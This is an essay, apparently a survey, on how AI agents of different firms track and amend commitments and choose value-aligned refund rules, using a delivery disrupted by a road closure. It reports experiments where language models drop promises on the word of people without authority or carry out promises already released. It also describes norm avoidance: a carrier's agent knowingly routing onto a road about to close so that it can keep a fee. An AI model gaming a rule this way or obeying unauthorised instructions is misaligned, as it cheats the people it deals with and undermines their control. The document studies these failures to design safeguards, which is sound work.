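On tests of mathematics, coding and tool use, teams with this mechanism beat strong alternatives by up to 18.7 points in task performance. They gained 10.2 points on a "responsibility" score, which averages how often agents report a failure, change course after it, overcome it and complete the task. Nguyen and colleagues' agents all shared one goal, so the results don't show how firms with opposed interests would behave. The arrangement still suits the delivery, because the buyer never agreed to have a rail company as its debtor.

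### The three commitments up to the road closure

The delivery adapts a procurement case from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*. Its three main commitments develop as follows, on the assumption that the buyer pays after inspection:

| | Supplier to buyer | Carrier to buyer | Buyer to supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The buyer has accepted the offer | The supplier has handed over the goods | The inspector has approved the delivered goods |
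| Outcome | The carrier has 90 conforming units by Monday | The units are at the warehouse by 18:00 on Wednesday | The supplier has 900 within a week |
| The supplier makes its offer | Conditional | – | – |
| Thursday: the buyer and the carrier accept | Detached | Conditional | Conditional |
| Monday: the supplier hands over the goods | Discharged | Detached | Conditional |
| Tuesday: the road closes | Discharged | Detached | Conditional |

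The road closure changes none of the three entries, because no rule makes a closed road count as a release or a new date. It does create a further commitment to the buyer, the carrier's duty to give notice. If the firms do nothing else, the carrier violates its delivery commitment on Wednesday evening and still owes the parts.

Two of the three commitments are outstanding when the road closes. The carrier's commitment to deliver is obvious. The other is a commitment to pay 900, whose condition has not yet been met. Wang and colleagues point out that people easily overlook commitments of this kind. No payment is due on Tuesday, so an agent that looks only for current tasks will not find it. If a new agreement then replaces the old one and omits the payment, the supplier may have shipped 90 units without being paid.

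### Messages, protocols and what they leave open

An interaction protocol specifies which messages the agents in each role can send and when. Commitments specify how those messages change what the agents owe each other. Older protocols fix the order of messages, which makes them rigid. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) instead builds agents on information protocols, which specify for each message what its sender must already know, what the sender must not know yet, and what the message itself decides. For instance, a buyer can send "buy" only if it knows the item and the price. "Buy" and "reject" decide the same field, so the buyer can send only one of them.

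In Kiko, a program called an adapter records every message an agent has sent or received. It uses this record to work out which messages the agent could send next, and presents them as partly completed forms. The developer writes only the decision rule, such as accepting any price below 20. The adapter checks the completed forms and blocks any set of messages that contradict one another. An agent that runs on a language model could choose among the forms in any way and still be unable to send a message out of turn.

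The protocol does not always determine who owes what. In one of Christie and colleagues' examples, the seller can rescind a quote. If the withdrawal reaches the buyer before the buyer accepts, the "buy" form disappears. But suppose the seller withdraws the quote one second before the buyer's agent accepts it, and the two messages cross. Both agents have followed the protocol, and both messages go into both records. The firms still need a constitutive rule to decide whether a sale exists, for instance that a withdrawal takes effect only when it reaches the buyer.

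A missing message is also ambiguous. Chopra and colleagues describe a seller that has shipped goods but received no payment, and cannot tell whether the payment message is late or the buyer never sent one. Their tools let a developer add a reminder policy, such as one reminder a day for up to five days. The buyer's agent could use the same method when the tracking record shows a delay but it has received no notice from the carrier.

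*Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2026) presents a language that lets a designer state more directly who decides what. Its *sayso* construct ranks the roles that may set each piece of information. In the paper's purchase example, the buyer outranks the seller on the item, the seller outranks the buyer on the price, and only the buyer can set the address. If both try to set the price at the same moment, the seller's attempt succeeds and the buyer's has no effect. Another construct, *nono*, marks pairs of actions that exclude each other, such as rejecting an offer and delivering the goods.

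A program then checks whether independent agents could break such an exclusion. The purchase example passes, but if the designer leaves out the line that makes accepting and rejecting exclusive, the buyer can accept, wait until the seller has instructed the shipper, and reject the goods as the shipper delivers them. The check finds this fault before anyone has built an agent. Checking the whole purchase protocol for dead ends took about half a second on a laptop.

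The firms would have to decide who has sayso over the delivery date. A harder problem is that once an action has set a value for an order, every later action has to use the same value, so the carrier can't replace "Wednesday" with "Friday". The designer could add a separate field for a revised date, but would need such a field for everything the firms might want to change. It seems better to leave amendments to the rules about commitments.

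*Tosca* (2017) connects the two levels. From commitments and an information protocol, it generates a further protocol that keeps debtor and creditor in agreement about each commitment. The delivery needs this further protocol on Monday because the supplier and the carrier both know about the handover, but the buyer's records will still show the carrier's commitment as conditional unless somebody tells the buyer.

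Alternatively, all three firms could consult one shared ledger. Christie and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on central stores of commitments, because they want agents to work without a central system. They suggest that an adapter could one day offer "discharge this commitment" as a form, but they have not built this. Firms that already trade through a marketplace lose little by letting it keep the ledger, provided each firm also keeps its own copy of the messages on which the entries are based.

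### Who may release a promise

Suppose the supplier's agent writes to the carrier's agent on Tuesday, "Friday is fine, don't rush." The supplier hired the carrier and may be its biggest customer. But the carrier promised the Wednesday delivery to the buyer.

*Standing* is the relation that entitles someone to release a commitment. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) give it to the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the governing policy allows to release that commitment. Rank doesn't confer standing, so a manager can't release a promise made to a team member unless the policy allows it. Standing also depends on the particular promise, so the supplier can release the buyer from paying the 900 but can't release the carrier from delivering on Wednesday.

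The right response also depends on the kind of message. If the supplier's agent reports that the buyer is happy with Friday, that is only evidence of what the buyer said, so the carrier's agent should ask the buyer. Anyone can report that the road has closed, but the agent should check the claim. Once the buyer has cancelled, the supplier has no more authority to tell the carrier to "go ahead after all" than it had to cancel.

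Wei and colleagues tested whether language models follow these rules. In a company chat, Alice asks an assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to do so. Later somebody cancels, and after more office chatter a bot announces that the agenda is final. The researchers varied who cancels (Alice, a colleague she has named, another colleague, her manager or a bot) and how directly. They combined 15 situations, including one in which nobody cancels, with two policies, two lengths of delay, eight kinds of promise and three wordings, which makes 1,440 episodes. They used two kinds of promise to tune the set-up, and the results come from the 1,080 episodes with the other six.

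An assistant can make two kinds of error. In an *unauthorised release*, it drops a promise because someone without the authority to cancel it told it to. In an *override*, it carries out a promise that someone with that authority has released. Measuring only one error would reward crude strategies, such as dropping every promise to avoid overrides. The table gives the percentage of runs with each error, first without a policy and then with a one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel a promise. The number in an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

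| Model | Drops a promise that nobody cancelled | Overrides a valid release | Drops a promise on the word of someone without standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 → 67 | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 → 6 | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 → 6 | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 → 25 | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 → 28 | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 |

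The left-hand column matters because a model that forgets its promises looks like one that obeys whoever cancelled them. Llama drops promises about as often when nobody has cancelled them, so it mostly forgets. In the last column, the figures without a policy also exclude Alice's manager, whose authority is unclear when no policy covers it.

Model size affected the kind of error more than the amount. When Alice herself cancelled directly, the smaller Qwen model still booked the room in 69% of runs, and the larger one never did. The smaller model had usually replied with something like "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" a few turns before booking it. The larger Qwen model acted on cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. When a colleague cancelled directly, it dropped the promise in 89% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Letting two of the smaller models reason before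 they answered had much the same effect as increasing size. They made fewer overrides and, without a policy, more unauthorised releases.

Nearly every model also obeyed a colleague who told it to go ahead after Alice had cancelled. Without a policy, five of the models did this in 67% to 100% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did it in 8%.

### Stating the rule and keeping a ledger

The policy paragraph largely eliminated unauthorised release by the larger models. It did little to reduce overrides by the smaller models, and it more than doubled those by gpt-6-luna. Even a short statement of principle, beginning "A promise belongs to the person you made it to", reduced unauthorised release from 64% to 37% for the larger Qwen model and from 28% to 7% for gpt-6.1-sol, but it hardly affected gpt-6-luna.

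Wei and colleagues then gave the models a correct note from outside that named the open promise and its creditor. This reduced unauthorised release further, but it made overrides more common for three models, with Gemma's rising from 53% to 74%. The note still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled it, and the model acted on the note. When the researchers added a line recording the release, Gemma's overrides fell to 32% and gpt-6-luna's fell from 37% to 3%. A record of who owes what to whom can therefore do harm if it omits releases.

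An assistant in real use has nobody to give it correct notes, so the researchers let five of the models keep their own ledger. The models could add a promise, change its status and record who caused the change, and they saw the ledger after every message. Overrides fell from 67% to 6% for the smaller Qwen model, from 53% to 4% for Gemma and from 21% to zero for gpt-6-luna, and the larger Qwen model's few overrides also disappeared. Llama was the only model that mostly did not act on its own ledger entries.

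Without the policy, however, the ledger preserved the models' mistakes about who could cancel. The models recorded a cancellation by someone without standing to cancel as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on the entry. Adjusted for forgetting, Gemma's unauthorised releases rose from 11% to 55%.

Combining the policy with the ledger worked best. All five models had higher strict accuracy, which also requires the assistant to tell Alice when it acts on her delegate's cancellation, than with the policy alone. For gpt-6-luna it rose from 49% to 83%. The other four gained 4 to 10 points, small enough that the uncertainty ranges overlap.

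The workplace was scripted and English-only. Only Alice answered questions, always truthfully, so a model that sensibly asked another colleague to confirm something got no reply. One kind of promise was flawed because Alice asked for an announcement to be posted but never supplied its text, which explains part of the forgetting. Most conditions ran once, with reasoning switched off in the open models. The two Qwen models also differed in numerical precision and server, so size may not explain the whole difference between them.

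The bigger difference between the experiment and the delivery is that the assistant had no stake in the outcome, whereas a carrier with a late truck benefits from believing that somebody has released it from the Wednesday date. Alice is also one person, while the buyer is a company, so the contract has to name who can release the carrier on the buyer's behalf.

### Changing the agreement after the road closes

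The buyer wants the parts on Friday, so the firms need to amend the commitment rather than release the carrier altogether. Wang and colleagues set two main conditions for an amendment.

Each firm must consent to the exact text of the change. The system computes a hash of that text, a short code that changes whenever any part of the text changes, and each firm's confirmation refers to that code. If the buyer confirms "Friday, 12:00" and the carrier then edits it to "Friday, 18:00", the buyer's confirmation no longer counts. Silence doesn't count as confirmation, and neither does a message that the decision is still pending. The system works out from the existing agreement which firms have to confirm, so the agent that proposes the change can't leave any of them out.

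The amendment must also deal with every outstanding obligation, including commitments whose conditions have not yet been met. The system takes the list of obligations from the ledger, regardless of which ones the proposal mentions. The amendment must either *carry* each obligation forward unchanged, *discharge* it because the outcome has occurred, *excuse* it under an agreed exception, record a *breach*, or *waive* it with the creditor's authority. If the amendment omits any obligation, the system rejects the whole amendment. The old agreement stays in force until the system has every confirmation, and then all the changes take effect at once.

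A postponement fits none of the five treatments, because a commitment with a new date is not unchanged. A later version of the system therefore lets a new commitment supersede an old one and keeps a link between them. For the delivery, an amendment on Tuesday evening could look like this:

| Commitment | State before the amendment | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier hands over the goods | Discharged | None needed |
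| Carrier delivers by Wednesday | Detached | Superseded by a commitment to deliver by 18:00 on Friday |
| Buyer pays 900 after approval | Conditional | Carried forward unchanged |
| Buyer pays the carrier extra for a faster route | Does not exist | Created, if the buyer agrees to the fee |

The buyer and the carrier clearly have to confirm, but it is less clear whether the supplier does. The wording of the buyer's promise to pay stays the same, but the inspector can't approve the goods before they arrive, so the supplier gets its money two days later. A supplier that has to pay wages on Thursday would want a say. Under the rule in *Collaboration Contracts*, firms have to confirm if their rights or duties change, so the contract should state whether a later payment counts as such a change.

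Many disruptions do not require amending the agreement. The carrier can choose another road on its own if the truck still arrives on time. The firms could also agree beforehand that a confirmed road closure extends the deadline by two days. Using that clause would not change the agreement, so the system would only have to check that the closure was real and that nobody had already used the extension.

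### Tests of the amendment rules

Wang and colleagues tested these rules by removing them one at a time. A mid-sized open Qwen model ran simulated business cases, once with the full system and once without one safeguard. Each comparison used 50 ordinary cases and 50 "challenge" cases with a trap, such as a proposal that omits an obligation. An outcome counted as correct if the final ledger matched what the case required, including the treatment of every obligation.

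The clearest result came from changing where the system got its list of obligations. When it took the list from the ledger, 37 of the 50 challenge cases (74%) ended correctly, compared with 16 (32%) when it accepted the list in the agent's proposal. Both versions got 30 of the 50 ordinary cases right, so the safeguard did not measurably reduce accuracy there, although 60% is a poor rate for routine business. The safeguard also changed how the agents behaved before the final check for bad amendments. In 17 of the 24 cases that only the full system got right, the agents without the safeguard had already gone wrong by looping or giving up.

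In a second comparison, the reduced system did better. The full system kept commitments with unmet conditions, like the buyer's payment, on the list to be checked, and the reduced system ignored them. On the challenge cases, the full system succeeded once in 50 and the reduced system ten times. The researchers recorded which actions failed but not their exact content, so they can't tell whether the safeguard blocked legitimate amendments or the reduced system succeeded by taking unsafe shortcuts.

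They looked for a cause in 40 new cases, half of which tested this safeguard. Every run in that half failed, with or without the safeguard. For a new freight fee, the agents first asked the buyer to confirm as creditor, although most of their proposals named the carrier. The simulation allowed only one confirmation, so they could not correct the mistake. This explains why those cases provided no evidence about the safeguard, but it doesn't explain the original reversal. The argument for including the unpaid 900 in an amendment is still that somebody owes it. The experiment doesn't support any particular way of enforcing the check.

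Other results suggest that the agents struggled more with the procedure than with the rules. In an earlier experiment, agents submitted 62 amendments and the system accepted one. Most of the rejected amendments used treatments that did not exist, typically "postponement". The word reasonably described what the agents wanted, but none of the five valid treatments was equivalent. A designer could avoid many such failures by giving agents a menu of valid treatments that includes postponement.

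Wang and colleagues also compared their system, on 477 cases, with a second implementation that split the same functions into separate modules. The two got 53 and 54 right, about 11% each. In over 90% of the runs the agents never attempted the action the case was about, and neither system completed an amendment. Many attempts to put an agreement into effect failed because a confirmation was missing. Tying consent to the exact content protects each firm, but the agents must collect confirmations again after every late edit.

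One run did get from first offer to final closure. Three agents, each with its own conversation history, needed nine draft agreements before one took effect, at step 64 of the simulation. Delivery was due at step 65, but transport took two steps, so the supplier was bound to be late. The system had checked only that the deadline lay in the future. A road then closed and the supplier's capacity fell. The agents agreed on another route, an extra freight fee and new deadlines, the buyer formally waived the earlier lateness, and the 20 units already delivered counted towards the total of 75. The agents closed the agreement at step 122, and the final record passed all 68 checks. The developers had worked on this known case until a run succeeded, so it shows that the whole process can be completed but does not give a success rate.

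### What a commitment record must contain

Wang and colleagues give each commitment an identifier, a debtor, a creditor, a condition, an outcome, a deadline, a source of authority, required evidence and a remedy. The experiments with Alice's assistant add the current status and who changed it. For the carrier's new commitment, the entry in the ledger could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
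|---|---|---|
| Identifier and predecessor | Delivery 2, which supersedes Delivery 1 | The carrier appears to owe two deliveries, or none |
| Debtor and creditor | The carrier's firm and the buyer's firm | The debt disappears with the agent that made it |
| Condition | Handover to the carrier, met on Monday | Nobody can tell whether the carrier has to act yet |
| Outcome and deadline | 90 conforming units at the warehouse by 18:00 on Friday | The firms measure lateness against different dates |
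| Authority | Both firms' confirmations, with the hash of the text they confirmed | One firm can edit the terms after the other has agreed |
| Who may release it | The buyer's purchasing department | The carrier accepts a release from the supplier |
| Status, with the person or agent that changed it | Open since Tuesday evening | An agent carries out a promise that the buyer has released |
| Evidence | The warehouse's unloading record and the inspector's approval | The carrier's own message counts as proof of delivery |
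| Earlier performance | 0 of 90 units | The buyer demands goods that it already has, or the carrier counts them twice |
| Consequence of a breach | The clause that applies | The firms negotiate the consequence after the breach |

The old entry stays in the ledger, marked as superseded, because a later dispute may depend on what the carrier owed on Wednesday morning. The agents should see the current entries before every decision, as in the experiment with the assistant's own ledger, but they shouldn't have final control over what the entries contain. When the carrier's agent submits a release, the program that keeps the ledger can check the sender against the field that lists who may release the commitment, and leave the status unchanged if they don't match.

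## Choosing rules by the values they serve

The last field in the carrier's ledger entry names the clause that applies after a breach, and the firms still have to choose that clause. Suppose that for the next order the buyer hires the carrier itself and pays the freight charge of 90 in advance. The firms are considering two refund rules:

- *Strict rule*: if the goods arrive late, the carrier refunds the 90.
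- *Excuse rule*: if the goods arrive late, the carrier refunds the 90, unless a confirmed road closure caused the delay.

Agents can comply with either rule, and a program can check both, so the choice depends on what the firms value. The buyer might argue that the strict rule makes deliveries more reliable, and the carrier might reply that it is unfair to pay for a closed road.

### Measuring how well a norm serves a value

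Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, proposed a way to put numbers on such arguments, and Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restated it with a slightly different average. The measure has four ingredients:

- A *world* (S, A, T) consists of states S, actions A and transitions T ⊆ S × A × S. The transition (*s*, *a*, *s*′) means that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′.
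- A *normative world* is the same world after a norm *n* has changed some transitions, and perhaps added new states. Without taxes, for example, payday raises a person's money by the full salary. Under a norm that imposes a 20% tax, it raises it by 80% of the salary.
- A *preference* Pr*ᵥ*(*s*, *s*′) is a number from −1 to 1. It states how much somebody prefers *s*′ to *s* when considering only the value *v*. A positive number means that the later state is better.
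- A *path* is a sequence of transitions, each starting where the previous one ended.

The alignment of norm *n* with value *v* is the average preference along the paths of the normative world. In Barez and Torr's version, P is the set of these paths and |*p*| the number of steps in path *p*:

D(*n*, *v*) = (1/|P|) Σ*ₚ* (1/|*p*|) Σ*_d* Pr*ᵥ*(state before step *d*, state after step *d*)

The formula averages the scores of the steps within each path, then averages those results across paths. Subtracting one norm's result from another's compares the two.

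Barez and Torr illustrate this with a self-driving car. A norm to drive slowly keeps the car in the state "safe", so nothing changes and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. A norm that allows fast driving can take the car from "safe" to "unsafe" (−0.2) and on to "accident" (−0.4), and its alignment is about −0.22. They define the sign the other way round at one point, but this example follows the convention above. The measure is limited because it records changes, not how good a state is. A car that stayed in the state "accident" forever would also score 0, so a designer should compare only norms that start from the same situation.

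### Two refund rules in numbers

Two paths are enough to compare the refund rules. Either the goods arrive on time and the carrier keeps the fee, or a road closes, the goods arrive late, and the rule determines who gets the fee. The rules treat avoidable delays alike, so leaving those out doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose the company running the marketplace assigns these scores:

| Step | Fairness | Reliability |
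|---|---|---|
| The goods arrive on time | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The carrier keeps the fee after delivering on time | 0.2 | 0 |
| The goods arrive late because of the closure | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Strict rule: the carrier refunds the fee | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Excuse rule: the carrier keeps the fee | 0.2 | 0 |

The marketplace considers it unfair to charge the carrier for a delay it could not prevent. It also considers the strict rule slightly better for reliability, because the buyer can count on getting either the goods on time or a refund.

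For the strict rule and fairness, the on-time path averages (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2 and the road-closure path averages (−0.2 − 0.2)/2 = −0.2. The alignment is the average of the two, which is 0. The other results follow in the same way:

| | Fairness | Reliability | Average of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Excuse rule | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

The excuse rule ranks higher. Changing one of the ten scores, the fairness of the refund, from −0.2 to 0.2 reverses the ranking, because it raises the strict rule's alignment with fairness to 0.10 and its average to 0.075. With the other nine scores fixed, the ranking changes at exactly 0, so the strict rule ranks higher if refunding the fee makes the outcome fairer and lower if it makes the outcome less fair. The buyer and the carrier were originally arguing about whether the refund was fair.

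A fairness score of −0.2 is reasonable if fairness means that nobody pays for a delay they could not prevent, and 0.2 is reasonable if it means that nobody pays for a service they did not receive. In the model of Sierra and colleagues, preferences for a value depend on the properties of a state that matter to that value, but they leave open how to turn those properties into scores. Somebody therefore has to decide what "fair" covers, as with the open terms in constitutive rules. The equal weighting of the two values is also a judgement. With the original scores, the strict rule would score higher overall if reliability had more than two-thirds of the total weight.

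The calculation is still useful because it isolates the disagreement. Firms that fill in the table separately may find that they agree on nine scores and need to discuss only the tenth.

### Where the model can mislead

Barez and Torr simplify the formula by treating all paths as equally likely. If roads close on only one delivery in 20, the gap between the two rules shrinks from 0.025 to 0.0025. The ranking stays the same only because the rules differ on a single path.

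The way a designer divides events into steps can matter more. Suppose a refund involves two extra steps, a request and a bank transfer, which affect neither value and therefore score 0. In Barez and Torr's version, the strict rule's average rises from 0.025 to 0.075 and overtakes the excuse rule, only because the extra steps dilute the bad ones on that path. Sierra and colleagues divide the total by the number of steps in all the paths together, so the strict rule's average falls to about 0.017. They also suggest sampling random paths of a fixed length, since listing every path is rarely practical, and the two versions then agree.

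The largest uncertainty is how the carrier will behave. A carrier about to lose 90 might pay a toll of 60 for a detour and arrive on time. If it always did so, the strict rule's road-closure path would resemble its on-time path, and the rule's average would rise to 0.25, five times that of the excuse rule. Even if the toll made the outcome somewhat less fair, this prediction would matter more than most of the scores in the table. Sierra and colleagues assume that norms work through incentives, but the firms can't take that for granted with a language model.

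Rules also interact. A carrier that is late and fails to give notice would owe both the refund of 90 and the late charge of 45, which might be too much even if each rule looks fair alone. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* therefore treats measuring how much each norm promotes or demotes each value as a step towards assessing a whole set of norms. Sierra and colleagues' definition lets the designer apply all the norms to the world at once and score the result.

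### Learning values from choices

A designer can try to infer scores and weights from what people choose instead of assigning them by hand. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) does this with the choices of 388 train travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller chose nine times between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the 3,492 choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. Their algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value, sorts the travellers into groups, and gives each group its own *value system*, which here means a set of weights for the three values.

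A single value system matched 80.7% of the choices. It put almost all the weight on comfort, possibly because the researchers had left comfort undefined in the 28% of comparisons where one route had fewer changes but longer waits. Three value systems matched 84.5%. About 262 travellers cared mainly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. The algorithm was not given the purpose of any trip, yet 23% of the time-conscious group were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences.

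However, the number of groups was partly the researchers' choice. The algorithm always used as many groups as it was allowed, and the index the researchers had designed to find the best number favoured two. They preferred three because two groups hardly improved on one. The researchers also supplied the definition of comfort, so the travellers never said what it meant to them.

Choices can also fail to reveal which value somebody cares about. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on simulated agents whose true value weights were known. The method first learns what each value means from comparisons, then uses an agent's behaviour to infer how much weight it gives each value. The learned value systems correctly ranked over 99% of test pairs for firefighters who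 weighed professional caution against saving lives at any cost, and at least 95% for drivers in a simulation of Shanghai's road network.

The method nevertheless inferred some drivers' weights incorrectly. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0 and efficiency a weight of 0.67, but the method inferred 0.15 and 0.45. Faster roads also used less fuel, so both sets of weights led to the same routes.

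The buyer's purchasing history would have the same weakness. Punctual deliveries are both fair and reliable, so even a thousand of them would not show which quality the buyer values more. Only rare cases like the road closure separate the two. The firms would learn more by asking each other about such cases. They should also ask what each means by "fair", because both methods assume that everyone means the same thing by each value. The researchers themselves doubt that this holds in multicultural societies.

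### Agreement between groups

If people's values differ widely, a single compromise may represent nobody well. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, developed a method that can produce several agreements and needs no central program to collect everybody's values. Each participant starts with weights for the values, a judgement of how well each option serves each value, and a tolerance for departing from these. The participant's agent then repeatedly moves its position towards its neighbours' positions, but is also pulled back towards its original position, more strongly on values the participant considers important. Two agents disconnect when the distance between their positions exceeds the smaller of their tolerances. Each group that stays connected settles on one agreement.

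The researchers applied this to 876 people who took part in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. With the lowest tolerance, the participants formed 45 groups, many with only one member. Raising the tolerance reduced these to eight groups, then three, then one. One of the eight groups ranked becoming the country's supplier of sustainable energy first among six options, and another ranked it last. Survey data from 36 European countries likewise produced eleven, two or one groups, depending on the tolerance.

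As expected, participants ended up closer to their own group's agreement than to a single agreement for everybody, because the method lets them leave a group that drifts too far from them. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the tolerances from the distances between participants rather than asking them how much they would concede. The results therefore show how strongly the number of groups depends on tolerance, but not how many agreements the residents would have wanted.

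The buyer and the carrier can't use different refund rules for the same truck. But a marketplace could offer both rules as standard clauses, the strict one for members who put reliability first and the other for members who don't want to pay for closed roads. When a buyer from the first group hires a carrier from the second, they could settle the difference through the price. The carrier might accept the strict rule for a freight charge of 100.

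### Training an agent to follow the rule

Once the firms have chosen a rule, the carrier could train its agent to follow it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis, develops a pipeline for this kind of training. A reinforcement-learning agent pursues its task while supervised by advisers that represent stakeholders such as the user, the police or the manufacturer. The advisers supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and a logic-based program uses them to determine whether it does. The agent learns from these results to avoid violations. A separate algorithm extracts the arguments from data.

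In the refund case, one adviser could argue that the carrier is late and owes the 90. A second could reply that a closed road cancels the duty to pay, and a third could argue that the duty still applies because the closure had been public for a week. The stakeholders need a way to determine which argument defeats which, but they do not have to agree on a score for fairness.

The thesis also examines *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games a norm, for example by creating circumstances in which it no longer applies. Under the excuse rule, the carrier's agent could send a truck down a cheap road that it knows is about to close, deliver late and keep the fee. The thesis proposes and tests ways of reducing such behaviour during training. The firms can also change the rule to excuse only closures announced after the truck has left. The strict rule has the advantage of having no exception to exploit,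 which the fairness and reliability scores did not measure.

### Where the rules should come from

So far, the designer has started with values and chosen norms to serve them. This makes the reasons for a rule explicit, so the firms can revisit it when circumstances change. The drawback is that the designer must measure fairness and reliability on one scale. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that judging rules by their consequences eventually requires this.

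*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the foundation of alignment because people construct their preferences from values and reasons, change them over time, and adapt them to what is available. A small carrier that has always worked for one dominant buyer, for example, might score the strict rule as fair because it has never known anything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and they think everyone affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

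They also object to adding up different people's preferences. Suppose the three firms score the fairness of the refund themselves, with 0.8 from the buyer, 0.2 from the supplier and −0.4 from the carrier. The average is 0.2, the figure that made the strict rule win, even though the firm that has to pay objects. The main technical argument for adding up preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

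U(*x*) = *w*₁U₁(*x*) + *w*₂U₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙUₙ(*x*)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rational agents have to satisfy those axioms. They prefer approaches based on agreement. Under such an approach, the firms would look for a rule that the carrier could also accept, such as refunding half the fee.

When the road is closed, people in the trade would probably expect a good carrier to give prompt notice and look for another route, but not to insure its customers against every closure. A role standard based on these expectations favours the excuse rule for ordinary freight and the strict rule for a service that the carrier advertises as guaranteed. It does not settle how long a detour the carrier must accept, so the firms would have to negotiate that.

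Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a single score is reasonable in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. A freight charge of 90 seems to be such a setting, so their objection is weaker here than it would be for an assistant that advises someone for years. The objection still applies to how the buyer's own agent presents the choice. They argue that when a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision and does not pretend to know which option is better. The buyer's agent should therefore explain the two rules to the purchasing department rather than announce that 0.05 beats 0.025.

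*Governance by Design* puts values in a protected layer above the rules. Following the sociologist Talcott Parsons, it separates an institution's political constitution from "value anchors". The constitution covers permissible behaviour, amendments and the limits of authority, while the anchors determine which rules are permissible. A separate institution preserves the anchors, watches for drift from them and manages their revision.

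Such a layer would matter if buyers held a majority on the marketplace and voted to make late carriers refund ten times the fee. An anchor forbidding penalties out of proportion to the loss would block that rule even if the vote followed the amendment procedure. The anchor would not help to choose between the two refund rules, because both satisfy it. An anchor as broad as "fairness" would only shift the argument about the closed road to whoever interprets the anchor.

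The evidence for this layer is thin. The paper assessed OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, and the community around it against 64 indicators. It found at most 19% of the functions in place and no grounding in shared values. This shows that the layer is missing there, but not that adding it would help. The paper presents its scheme as a design specification, not a prediction of how agents will behave. It also acknowledges that hostile agents will try to get around institutions.

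The firms can combine these approaches. The excuse rule, limited to closures announced after departure, is a sensible starting point for ordinary freight because it fits what customers can expect of a carrier. If the buyer wants the strict rule instead, the firms can use the table of scores to find which judgement they disagree on, and the carrier can name a price for the extra risk. Whichever rule they adopt, they should record who gave each score and what that person meant by "fair", so that anyone amending the rule later doesn't have to guess.

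## Handling cultural differences in how rules are read

Two firms can agree on a norm such as "be punctual" and still expect different conduct, because people in different places read the same words differently. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) quotes norms from several countries. In Sudan, guests should arrive at a gathering no more than 10 minutes early or 5 to 10 minutes late. In Chile, people may arrive slightly late at a social gathering but should be on time for a business meeting. If the carrier's manager arrives 20 minutes late to a dinner celebrating the firms' first contract, that breaks the norm in Khartoum but probably not in Santiago. Arriving 20 minutes late to a business meeting would break the norm in Santiago too.

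The meaning of "be polite" varies in the same way. The norm for Singapore is to address the eldest in a household politely. The norm for Canada is not to bring up personal wealth, relationships or politics uninvited. An agent told to be polite would have to watch how it addresses people in Singapore and which subjects it raises in Canada.

### Six dimensions of a norm

Cheng and her co-authors took these norms from *NormAd* (2024), a dataset on etiquette in 75 countries that draws on an online guide called the Cultural Atlas. They describe each norm along six dimensions in three groups. The last column of the table applies the dimensions to the carrier's duty to give notice of a delay.

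| Group | Dimension | What it records | Lateness in Chile | Notice of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual frame | Cultural context | The society or group where the norm holds | Chile | Trade between the three firms |
| | Situational context | Whether it holds generally or in one kind of situation | General | A delivery that is running late |
| | Interactional context | Whether it applies between people, between a person and an AI system, or both | Between people | Between AI agents |
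| Norm specification | Domain of conduct | Behaviour, belief or language | Behaviour | Language |
| | Mode of articulation | A command, a description of what people do, or both | Both | A command |
| Mechanism of enforcement | Basis of adherence | Formal rules such as laws, or social pressure | Social pressure | The contract |

The interactional context is the most useful addition for AI agents. A model should recognise norms between people when it gives advice, and apply norms between people and AI to its own replies. In Egypt, for example, leaving a little food on the plate shows appreciation for the host, so a model can mislead a visitor by advising them to finish everything. It can break the Canadian privacy norm either by encouraging a user to ask a colleague about money or by asking the user itself. People may also expect different behaviour from an AI system than from a person, such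 as more deference.

The scheme has no category for norms between two AI agents, although most messages in the delivery would fall into one. Some labels are also debatable. Cheng and colleagues class the Chilean norm as general, although it distinguishes social gatherings from business meetings. An agent that relied on the label might apply the relaxed standard for social gatherings to a delivery slot.

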